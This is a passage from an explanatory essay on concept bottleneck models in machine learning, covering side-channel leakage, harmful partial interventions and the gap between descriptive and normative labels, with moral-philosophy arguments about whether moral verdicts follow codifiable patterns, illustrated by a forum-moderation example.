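Concept embedding models put the extra information inside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each single concept value with a vector, a list of numbers (16 of them in some of their bird experiments). For every input, the network computes two vectors per concept, one for the case that the concept is present and one for the case that it is absent. It also estimates the probability *p* that the concept is present, and mixes the two vectors accordingly:

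concept vector = *p* × present vector + (1 − *p*) × absent vector

The second stage receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. A person corrects a concept by setting *p* to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors.

Because the network computes these vectors afresh for each input, "present" can mean different things in different comments. Suppose the present vector for "contains a slur" is (1, 0) for an attack and (1, −1) for a quotation, and the absent vector is (0, 0) for both. The second stage multiplies the two numbers by 3 and 4, adds the results and subtracts 1. If the detector is 60 percent sure that each comment contains a slur, the attack scores 0.8 and the quotation −1.6, which gives removal probabilities of 0.69 and 0.17. When a moderator confirms that both contain a slur, the attack's probability rises to 0.88 and the quotation's falls to 0.12. Both outcomes are right,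 but the same correction moves the decisions in opposite directions, and the screen shows "contains a slur: present" for both.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made random corrections during training, replacing each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. Without this step, corrections made after training helped less. On a face-recognition task with 256 classes and only six concepts, the design was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts. Hybrid models were also accurate, but correcting their concepts had little effect, presumably because the second stage had learned to rely on the unnamed units.

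To test how much other information the vectors hold, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a model on a quarter of the bird concepts and then used its vectors to predict the other three quarters. A linear classifier was right 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 percent for a hybrid model. They took this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable, but it is at least as much a sign of leakage, since a vector named for one concept helps to predict others.

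In all these designs, as in the earlier forum example, the side channel can keep its old content after a correction. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let corrections spread to the unnamed units. Their model predicts how strongly the concepts and the unnamed units vary together for each input. With one concept and one unnamed unit, a correction shifts the unnamed unit by

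(covariance of the two / variance of the concept) × change in the concept's score

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, lowering the concept's score by 2 lowers the unnamed unit by 1. Marcou and colleagues caution that the method depends on the covariance the model learns. If that covariance is close to zero, the side channel barely changes.

They compared several designs on the bird photographs and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using both the full lists of concepts and much shorter ones. The short animal list had nine concepts, such as "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table gives the percentage of photographs each model identified correctly, without corrections.

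| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Strict model with yes-or-no concepts | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Marcou and colleagues' model | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Linear classifier given the true concept values | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

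(The end-to-end network also changes between lists because Marcou and colleagues matched the size of one of its layers to the number of concepts.)

The extra information hardly matters with the full lists, but with the short lists it adds about 20 points on birds and more than 23 on animals. Part of the reason, shown in the last row, is that even the true values of the nine animal concepts let a linear classifier identify only 76.2 percent of the photographs, far below the end-to-end network's 92.5 percent. The list is too short for better concept detectors to close that gap.

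For the birds, by contrast, the true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 84.9 percent accuracy, but the strict model reaches only 47.9 percent with its own predictions. Much of its shortfall must therefore come from concepts it predicts wrongly. Even if each of the 22 predictions were independently right 95 percent of the time, all 22 would be right for only 32 percent of photographs. The true values also have an unfair advantage because they describe the species, not the individual photograph, whereas the derivation above requires concepts computed from the input. This is how a linear classifier using the true values can beat the end-to-end network by 20 points. Tests of incompleteness that use this popular short list therefore partly measure how well a side channel makes up for poor concept detection.

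### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the concept list is incomplete, and that it can be harmless, although researchers usually treat leakage as a fault. The definition of this "benign leakage" splits a model's internal representation into a part, C̄ᵢ, that changes when someone corrects concept *i*, and a remainder, *R*, that stays the same. It then sets two conditions.

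Sufficiency requires that I(*Y*; *R*|*C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X*|*C*), where *C* now stands for the true concept values. This means the remainder should hold all the information in the input that is relevant to the label and missing from the concepts. In the slur example, it has to include whether the comment quotes or reclaims the word.

Localisation requires that I(*Y*; C̄ᵢ|*R*ᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ|*C*₋ᵢ), where *R*ᵢ is the remainder that belongs to concept *i* and −*i* means all the other concepts. C̄ᵢ, the part that a correction changes, should add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the unnamed units also recorded whether the comment contains a slur, the second stage could use that information instead, and changing the concept value might have no effect.

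To encourage these properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss. The model makes its prediction a second time with every concept set to its true value, and training penalises any error that remains. The best log loss in this situation is

H(*Y*|*C*, *R*) = H(*Y*|*C*) − I(*Y*; *R*|*C*)

Training cannot change H(*Y*|*C*), which depends only on the data, so it can lower the loss only by increasing I(*Y*; *R*|*C*), the quantity in the sufficiency condition. For the 100 comments with slurs, the true concept value leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about *Y*, and the model can reduce this only if the remainder distinguishes quotations from attacks. The proof assumes that the second stage is flexible enough to use the information and that corrections leave the remainder intact.

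The new term does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and when training supplies the true concept values, using them is simpler than storing the same facts again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, a network trained with the new term, but without any direct penalty for wrong concepts, still developed units that tracked the concepts fairly well.

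The main test used the bird data with 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a hybrid model 500 unnamed units, so that it could easily bypass the concepts, and compared it with a strict model that had learned its two stages independently.

| | Hybrid model with the new loss term | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (ROC-AUC) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

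ROC-AUC is the chance that a model gives a random photograph with the concept a higher concept score than a random one without it. So the hybrid model was far more accurate about species and almost as accurate about concepts. Correcting its concepts also raised its accuracy, and after several corrections it did better than the strict model did with all 22 concepts correct. Without the new term, corrections to the same kind of hybrid model had almost no effect. Marcou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own design. With 500 unnamed units, their model responded strongly to corrections if training included such a term and hardly at all if it did not.

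Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the two models used the concepts similarly. For each species, the second stage gives every unit a weight. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two strict models from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid model without the new term shared only 2.01 with the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from this that if the strict model counts as interpretable, the hybrid model should too.

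This comparison leaves out most of the model. The hybrid has 522 units, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. For example, 500 units with a weight of 0.05 each could contribute up to 25 points, while five concepts with a weight of 1 each could contribute only 5. The accuracy figures also show that something other than the 22 concepts matters a great deal, because the hybrid model was right where the strict model was wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs, even though the two predicted the concepts about equally well.

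Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. The second point seems to confuse explaining the model's decision with explaining the moderators' judgment. A strict model's concept values and weights fully explain its own decision, even when that decision is wrong, but they don't explain why moderators judged the comment differently. With a hybrid model, a user whose comment was removed can't be sure that the concepts shown on the screen were the reason.

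### When a correct value makes the decision worse

Benign leakage should at least let people improve a model's decisions by correcting its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the two conditions alone cannot guarantee this, because it also depends on how the second stage uses the information. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that the damage from correcting only some concepts can be arbitrarily large.

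Their construction also applies to the forum. Suppose that a comment's severity is 1 point for a slur plus 3 points for a veiled threat, and that the model has a concept for slurs but none for veiled threats. Its one unnamed unit is 0 if the model's slur value matches the presence of a veiled threat (1 if present, 0 if absent), and 1 if it doesn't. The second stage can compute whether there is a threat by comparing the unnamed unit with the slur value.

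Now a comment contains a slur but no threat, so its severity is 1. The detector misses the slur and outputs 0. This matches the absence of a threat, so the unnamed unit is also 0. The second stage correctly infers that there is no threat and gives a severity of 0, which is 1 point too low. A moderator then corrects the slur value to 1. The unnamed unit stays at 0, but the second stage now compares it with the corrected value and wrongly infers a threat. The severity becomes 1 + 3 = 4, which is 3 points too high, so the moderator's accurate correction has tripled the size of the error.

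Increasing the points the threat is worth can make the damage arbitrarily large. The construction satisfies localisation exactly, and it comes arbitrarily close to satisfying sufficiency if the detector makes few enough mistakes. A trained model might not contain anything like this, so Verghese and colleagues also looked for harmful corrections in practice. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

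With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average. But in 91.2 percent of the correction orders, the average loss was at some point higher than before any correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any increase in loss when one more concept becomes correct. This reduced the share to 51.4 percent and barely changed accuracy, from 78.2 to 78.1 percent.

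The 91.2 percent figure overstates the problem because it counts even tiny increases. The largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term and 0.0004 with the extra penalty. The result still matters for oversight because a moderator will usually correct one or two concepts, not all 50. Verghese and colleagues also found more harm when the concepts left out more of the relevant information, which is when people want a side channel.

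### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Neither concept accuracy nor the effect of corrections measures how many decisions depend on unnamed information. Debot and Marra (2025) proposed a direct test in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same decision.

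For the 100 comments with slurs, a model with a perfect side channel removes 70 and keeps 30. With the side channel fixed, it has to treat all 100 alike. If it removes them all, the two runs agree on 70 comments, so the score is 70 percent. The named concepts cannot explain the verdicts on the other 30. As with accuracy, averaging over the whole forum gives a much higher score. With 900 more comments whose verdicts the named concepts determine, it rises to 97 percent.

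Debot and Marra also turn the score into a training goal by penalising differences between the two runs. Developers can raise the penalty to make a model rely more on its concepts. In the slur example, once the concepts alone would remove all 100 comments, each additional comment on which the two runs agree means the model wrongly removes another quotation or reclaimed use.

Their experiments suggest that the penalty sometimes reduces accuracy only slightly. On a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities, the models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive from other attributes, such as hair colour. The most accurate model with a linear second stage was right 84.94 percent of the time without the penalty and 84.75 percent with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units until the penalty was added, when the largest weights belonged to concepts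 such as grey hair. The 0.19-point loss is close to a best case, though, because Debot and Marra chose the most accurate of the penalised models. Raising the score further reduced accuracy more.

The penalty also made models respond more to corrections, and it reduced reliance on the side channel more than either of two earlier methods that encourage models to use their concepts. One of those methods randomly turns off the side channel during training.

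Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels even when the concepts held all the information the task required. Their task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts identified the digits. When the second stage was a neural network, a penalty on side-channel use led the model to stop relying on it while staying accurate. When the second stage was linear, the model was accurate only if it used the side channel. A linear map cannot turn the two digits into the right class for their sum, so the side channel did part of the calculation.

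The same could happen in the earlier example of moderators who object to swearing only when it makes an attack worse. A side channel would fix the linear map's errors and make the concept list look incomplete, even though the list already covers the relevant facts.

Measures of information can miss this kind of reliance. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear model with complete concepts and one unnamed unit that already contains the answer. If all the weight is on that unit, the decision doesn't depend on the concept values, yet the concepts still get a perfect score for how much of the relevant information they contain. Measures of leakage can miss it too. Skirzyński and colleagues compared four designs by measuring how much more information about the label the predicted concepts contain than the true ones do. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, and an energy-based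 model scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

The Sidechannel Independence Score measures how many decisions depend on the side channel, but not what information they depend on. It also assumes the concept values are trustworthy, so Debot and Marra used yes-or-no concepts to prevent information from leaking through values in between. They tested only on images and left language to future work.

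The cases in which the two runs disagree could still help developers improve the list. Someone who read the 30 disputed comments would soon notice that they quote or reclaim slurs, and could add a concept for this. Marcou and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Shang and colleagues that partly automates the process. It adds unnamed directions to supply the missing information, then tries to match them with concepts people can name. This works for quotation, which is easy to describe and annotate. It is less likely to work for a quality that moderators or teachers recognise when they read the whole text but cannot put into words.

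## The case for judging the whole case directly

If moderators respond to something in a comment that they cannot name, no list of concepts will contain it, and a side channel will only store it in an unnamed unit. A more direct design is to collect verdicts on whole comments and train a model to predict them from the text. One argument for this design is that people don't make judgments such as "this comment breaks the rules" by first finding facts and then applying a rule, which is the process a concept bottleneck model imitates.

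Balagopalan and colleagues compared the two ways of reaching a verdict in a large labelling experiment. Some philosophers have argued since the 1980s, on different grounds, that descriptive features may not determine when a word such as "cruel" applies.

### Four invented codes

Balagopalan and colleagues made their four codes simple enough that the facts should decide every case, since any one of three features counts as a violation. The last column of the table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the shares of descriptive and normative labels marking an item as a violation.

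| Code | Prohibited features | Extra violations under descriptive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
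| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labelled each item in each condition. The 3,373 participants were crowdworkers in the United States and Canada. The codes leave out anything that requires specialist knowledge or guessing someone's intentions, so that a model could plausibly learn to detect the features. Some features still require judgment, such as whether a dog counts as large.

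The descriptive group never saw the code, while the normative group judged by it. The descriptive group's answers implied more violations under all four codes, and that group also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. If finding a violation meant only finding a prohibited feature, the two groups should have produced about the same share of violations.

Balagopalan and colleagues also give the average size of the gap ignoring its direction, which is about 10 points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. These figures are harder to interpret, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of what people think. If exactly half of all people would call an item a violation in either condition, two groups of 20 would still differ by 12.5 points on average by chance. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel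 out over 2,000 items.

When items were tested individually, the two conditions differed significantly on 37.8 percent of meals but on only 3.5 percent of comments. At a threshold of 0.05, the test can flag up to 5 percent of items even when there is no real difference. The meal result is far above that level, while the comment result is below it. For comments, there is good evidence of a small average shift but little evidence about any particular comment.

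The gap was usually larger for disputed items, defined as those with at least 20 percent disagreement among the descriptive labels. Among disputed meals, 63 percent got significantly different labels in the two conditions. The researchers selected items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, so an ordinary stream of photographs or comments would contain more clear cases, and the average gap would probably be smaller.

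### Giving the benefit of the doubt

One possible explanation is that the normative group knew more about the context. "High skin exposure" may mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore added a condition called descriptive-with-context. Participants in it answered the same factual questions but were also told what the answers were for, such as deciding whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" or whether a comment was "respectful". They still did not see the code.

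The added context did not close the gap. For meals and pets, the answers did not differ significantly from those of the plain descriptive group. For comments, the share of items that differed significantly from the normative labels rose from about 4 to 10 percent. Asking whether an item complied with the code, rather than whether it violated it, made no significant difference.

Their own suggestion is that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A mistake about a fact only misdescribes the world, but a mistaken verdict may harm someone. A short calculation shows how this could produce the gap. Suppose that a wrong finding of violation costs *F* and a missed violation costs *M*. A person who is sure to degree *p* that the item breaks the code does best to report a violation only if

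*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if a wrongful finding is three times as bad. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a dog is large will then answer yes to "Is this dog large?" and no to "Does this dog break the code?" without contradiction. The two answers will differ mainly in close cases, which fits the larger gap on disputed meals.

The experiment does not establish this explanation. In *Study* (2023), an MIT news report, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The explanation also fits poorly with the claim that normative judgment is holistic, because the person in the example still judges a fact and applies a rule, and only wants more certainty about the fact before applying it.

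### What the labels did to trained models

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them against normative verdicts on new items. Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate under all four codes and reported too many violations. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

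On comments, changing the labels also improved accuracy more than changing the model. Replacing a small language model with a larger one raised accuracy by 2.12 percent when both learned from descriptive labels. Training the small model on normative labels instead raised it by 5.54 percent. These results varied a lot from run to run, and not every statistical test found a significant gap, but the researchers found the same excess of violations in a large existing collection of comments.

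Unsurprisingly, a model predicts normative verdicts better after learning from normative verdicts. The size of the difference is the useful result, since developers often buy or reuse descriptive labels because they are cheap. According to Zewe, the team wanted to find out whether a little further training on normative labels would repair a model first trained on descriptive ones. The team also hoped to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers, who may separate facts from verdicts better than crowdworkers do.

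All of the models were multitask models rather than concept bottlenecks, so they did not compute the verdict from the features. The experiment therefore compared two sources of labels, and the fixed rule "any feature means a violation" had produced the descriptive verdicts before training. A real bottleneck for this task could learn its concepts from the descriptive answers and learn how to map those concepts to labels from the normative verdicts.

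### How a fixed rule multiplies small errors

The "any feature" rule can turn a small difference in how people report facts into a large difference in verdicts. Take a small, well-groomed and placid dog, which has none of the three prohibited features. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports each feature 10 percent of the time, and these mistakes are independent. The chance of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the rule produces a false violation 27 percent of the time. With ten features, it would do so 65 percent of the time.

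Missed features don't add up in the same way. If a dog has exactly one prohibited feature and the labeller misses it 10 percent of the time, the dog is wrongly allowed only if the labeller also reports neither of the other two, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 percent, of cases. A labeller who is equally likely to make either kind of mistake about a fact will therefore reach verdicts that lean harsh.

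Now suppose that people who know the code are more careful and wrongly report each feature only 5 percent of the time. Applying the same rule to their answers gives 14 percent false violations. The two groups differ by 5 points on each feature but by almost 13 points on the verdict, which is not far below the gaps for meals and pets. Yet both groups check the features one by one and then apply the rule. A large gap between descriptive and normative verdicts therefore doesn't prove that people judge the case as a whole.

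A smaller check by Balagopalan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared people who gave their verdict before assessing the features with people who gave it afterwards, and found no significant difference in the verdicts. If people were lenient because they judged the whole item first, considering the features first should have changed their verdicts. Their verdicts seem to depend more on whether they know that their answer will count as a finding against something or someone.

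Order can matter in weightier decisions. In an older experiment by Simon and Mahan, which Balagopalan and colleagues discuss, jurors were less likely to convict if they first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act, so breaking up a judgment does not always lead to harsher results. Legal systems also differ in practice. Juries usually return a verdict without reporting separate findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues consider it an open question whether facts or verdict should come first.

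### What a trained concept-to-label map could correct

If people are more lenient by the same amount in every case, a bottleneck can learn this from their verdicts without any new concepts. In the forum model, a comment that only attacks someone scores 0, which gives a removal probability of 0.5. If the moderators are more lenient by one point on every comment, training lowers the starting value from −3 to −4. The comment then scores −1, and its removal probability falls to 0.27.

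A bottleneck model can also learn to give the benefit of the doubt if it passes on how certain each concept is. Suppose that 60 percent of annotators call one dog large and 95 percent call another large, and that the normative judges usually clear the first and reject the second. A map with a weight of 10 for "large" and a starting value of −7.5 gives the dogs scores of −1.5 and 2, which correspond to violation probabilities of 0.18 and 0.88. A model that rounds its concept values would count both dogs as large and give them the same probability.

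No such adjustment helps if leniency varies between cases with the same concept values. Suppose 60 percent of annotators call each of two dogs large, and the answers about grooming and aggression are also the same for both. One dog is asleep on a sofa in a small flat, and only 10 percent of judges say it breaks the pet code. The other is standing in a field, and 50 percent say so. A strict bottleneck must give both dogs the same probability. The best it can do is 30 percent, which is 20 points wrong for each. This is the completeness problem again, and a model that takes the whole photograph as input could avoid it.

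The published results don't show which kind of difference is more common. Balagopalan and colleagues plotted the share of normative violations for items with the same share of descriptive violations. Many items fell outside the range expected if the two conditions were equivalent, but a uniform shift would also cause this. In a preliminary comparison, the model trained on descriptive labels predicted violations more often than the model trained on normative labels, by 13.48 percent for comments that mention men and 14.55 percent for comments that mention women. These gaps are similar, but two groups are too few to settle the matter. A better test would be to train a strict bottleneck on the same items, with concepts from the descriptive answers and verdicts from the normative ones, and compare it with an end-to-end model.

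Another remedy would be to show the code to the people who annotate the concepts. They would probably become more cautious about calling a dog large, since the normative group reported almost every feature less often. But "large" would then partly mean "too large for this building". The label would include part of the verdict, so an owner disputing the decision could no longer check the label by measuring the dog.

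*NoRA* (2026), a dataset about what to do next in scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint, takes the opposite approach. Its annotators first list five to ten facts about each scene, avoiding words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" when they can describe the visible evidence instead. They then link the facts to reasons such as safety, privacy or politeness. This keeps moral judgments out of the list of facts. But if the results with the four codes carry over, people may apply a different standard to a fact when they record it without thinking about the decision.

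### Rules judged one at a time, and rules with a purpose

Later research has mostly studied the question in other ways rather than repeating the experiment. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports tests of language models that decide whether a scenario breaks any of 57 rules. The researchers asked about each rule twice, first giving the models only that rule and then the full set, and collected five answers each time. The models found a rule violated less often when given the full set.

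This resembles the human result, but both versions of the question ask for a verdict, so the difference between facts and norms cannot explain it. Splitting one judgment into many may lead to more findings of violation. The comparison alone does not show which answers are right, so the full set may also cause the models to miss real violations. Even a low error rate is a serious problem with so many rules. If a model wrongly reports a violation of each of 57 rules 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, 44 percent of harmless scenarios will appear to break at least one rule.

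People also consider a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment about an apartment where shoes are forbidden to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but doesn't defeat its purpose. Someone in muddy socks would do the reverse. People's judgments about whether someone has broken a rule depend on both its wording and its purpose, and on other factors that strengthen the effect of one or the other.

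A model whose only concept is "wearing shoes" cannot reproduce these judgments. Adding "likely to dirty the floor" would cover the example, and a flexible concept-to-label map could combine the two. The codes in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues may have understated this problem, because they listed features and left little room for an appeal to purpose. Real forum rules often have purposes that are harder to describe than a clean floor. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* reports that language models that judge such cases directly come close to people's answers, with very high correlations in earlier tests. Their answers to the same question vary less than people's do.

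### Reasons that change sides

The philosophical argument begins with the idea that the same feature can count for a judgment in one case and against it in another. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher most closely associated with this idea, calls it the holism of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives a non-moral example. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have just taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour as a protest against an unjust law.

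A linear concept-to-label map cannot represent holism, because it gives every concept one fixed weight. It resembles W. D. Ross's 1930 moral theory, in which considerations such as keeping a promise always count in favour of an act, although other considerations may outweigh them. A fixed-weight model can reproduce many changes of mind. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, then learns that it cost many more lives and judges it wrong. Weights of −1, 3 and −10 give running totals of −1, 2 and −8, whose signs match the three verdicts.

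Fixed weights fail when a feature really changes sides. Suppose that moderators think a joke makes a rude comment milder in an ordinary thread, but makes it worse under an obituary. A linear map has to give "joke" the same weight in both places. A map that can multiply concepts together does better:

effect of the joke = −1 × joke + 3 × joke × obituary

The joke now lowers the score by 1 in an ordinary thread and raises it by 2 under an obituary. Holism therefore rules out only bottlenecks with a simple second stage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers who defend moral principles make the same point. They reply that whether a reason counts for or against an act may vary in regular ways, which a rule could describe.

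The stronger claim is uncodifiability, which means that no set of principles connects the descriptive features of acts with the right moral verdicts. Dancy illustrates the difficulty with promises. A promise is usually a reason to do what one promised, but perhaps not if the act is immoral, or if someone extracted the promise by force. Each exception lengthens the principle, and the list has no obvious end. Even a finite list can be too long for a model to learn. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and most will never appear in the training data, which matters if any concept can change the effect of any other.

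Dancy adds that the absence of force only allows a promise to be a reason to do what was promised, and is not itself a reason to do it. A concept-to-label map can ignore this distinction and still get the verdict right, but an explanation on a moderator's screen could not, because "Not under an obituary: present" would look like a point in the comment's favour.

Uncodifiability also creates a problem for those who believe in it. The philosopher Selim Berker asked what it means for a feature to count in favour of an act if no finite method can combine such features into a verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berker thinks this leaves particularists, who deny that moral thought depends on principles, without a coherent notion of a reason. The objection also applies to machines. If the effect of "attacks a person" depends on everything else in the comment in a way that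 nobody can state, a display that credits it with 3 points gives the moderator little information.

### Must there be a pattern?

John McDowell gave the best-known argument that descriptive features may not be enough. He accepted that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, but it does not follow that all cruel acts share something one could describe without the idea of cruelty. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* (2014) quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which range from kicking a dog to forgetting to include someone on a party's guest list. A spinal tap also causes pain but is not cruel. Philosophers call this view shapelessness because it holds that cruel acts have no common "shape" at the descriptive level.

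Debbie Roberts, another defender of the view, thinks an outsider could not learn to apply a word like "cruel" correctly without engaging with the values behind it. A strict bottleneck whose concepts are all neutral facts is in much the same position as this outsider. If developers added "cruel" itself to the list of concepts, the network that detects the concepts would make the moral judgment, and the readable second stage would only pass it on.

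Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that there must be a pattern, because people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates their argument with games. Chess, tennis and patience may have no single feature in common. But if every game has at least one of the features F1, F2 and F3, "F1 or F2 or F3" is a feature that all games share. A linear map can express this. With a weight of 1 for each feature and a starting value of −0.5, the score is positive whenever at least one feature is present.

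Tsu doubts that learning requires a pattern of this kind. Nobody has produced a convincing list of features that covers all games, and if the list is too long to write down, it is unclear how anyone could learn it. People may instead learn what typical examples are like. They recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which is hard to explain if they check both against the same complete definition. They may also learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly". McDowell himself thinks that people who share a way of life learn to see the point of a word, and that the cases are similar in that these people respond to them in the same way.

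These alternatives weaken the claim that a pattern must exist, but they are less of a problem for bottleneck models, because a weighted sum of typical features can recognise most birds even if no feature belongs to all of them. Tsu also mentions jade, a single word for two different minerals, and dismisses "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial a pattern to interest a philosopher. That pattern would still work well for an engineer because the list has only two entries and is unlikely to grow, whereas a list for "cruel" would keep growing as people find new ways to be cruel.

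Väyrynen makes a different objection, that shapelessness has little to do with values. "Painful", "red" and "horse" are just as hard to define without using the word itself. The literature also offers no direct argument that cruel acts have no descriptive pattern at all, which is a stronger claim than that the meaning of "cruel" does not contain one. If this is right, normative tasks are not a special case in principle. Image models recognise horses reliably although nobody can write a complete definition of a horse, and a network might learn to recognise cruelty in the same way.

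Early evidence from moral judgment supports this comparison. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presents Delphi, a language model trained on a large collection of people's judgments about everyday situations. It predicted 92.8 percent of the judgments in new examples from the same collection, whereas GPT-3 predicted 60.2 percent. So people's moral verdicts are regular enough for a large network to learn, but this does not show that a short list of neutral facts can capture the regularity. Delphi read whole descriptions in ordinary language and had about 11 billion parameters. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there is a pattern, a bottleneck with 30 concepts could still miss much of it.

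In at least one case, researchers used a direct model to find the missing concepts. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compares a neural network with a readable model that predicted people's moral choices from calculated benefits and named principles. The network was more accurate at first, so the researchers looked for the problems on which it did much better, worked out what those problems had in common, and added six new features to the readable model. This raised the readable model's accuracy to 77.1 percent, nearly matching the network's. Giving the network the problem types they had identified helped only when training data were scarce, which suggests that with enough data it had already learned the same distinctions.

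## Whether a concept's value means what its name says

A moderator audits the forum model by checking the concept values on the screen. This audits the decision only if each value contains nothing beyond what its name describes.

Suppose the slur detector outputs 0.95 for abuse, 0.60 for comments that only quote a slur, and 0.05 for comments without one. Every value rounds to the correct label, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. If the second stage multiplies the value by 10 and subtracts 7.75, abuse scores 1.75 and quotation scores −1.75, which gives removal probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. The model separates abuse from quotation correctly, but none of the displayed concepts represents that difference.

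Now a moderator looks at one of the quotations, sees 0.60, and confirms that the comment contains a slur. This sets the value to 1 and raises the removal probability to 0.90, so entering a true fact has made a correct decision wrong. The moderator could not have predicted this from the 0.60, because it could equally have meant that the detector was unsure about the word.

### The first tests

Koh and colleagues had seen a sign of leakage in one of their x-ray models, and in 2021 two workshop papers turned it into a general objection. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a concept's value. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), the maps often covered background as well as the concept's location. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi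 and colleagues, 2026) adds that this problem appeared under all three ways of training, although independent training put the least extra information into the concept values.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained the two stages jointly and found leakage even when they forced the concepts to be uncorrelated. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports that concepts with yes-or-no values also leaked, though less. A yes-or-no value can leak only by being wrong. For example, the detector could output "no slur" for quotations so that the second stage keeps them. Anyone who compared the outputs with the comments would find those errors, whereas a value of 0.60 would look correct.

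In 2022, Havasi and colleagues connected leakage to incomplete concept lists, which can lead a model to encode the missing information in its concept values. They proposed the side channel described earlier and a model that predicts yes-or-no concepts one after another, so that each prediction can depend on the earlier ones.

### Measuring leakage

Let *Y* be the label, *C* the true concept values and Ĉ the predicted ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* defines

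leakage = I(*Y*; Ĉ|*C*) = H(*Y*|*C*) − H(*Y*|Ĉ, *C*)

Leakage is how much someone who already knows the true concept values learns about the label from the predicted ones. For the earlier 100 comments with slurs, the true value leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The predicted values, 0.95 and 0.60, remove all of it, so the leakage is 0.88 bits.

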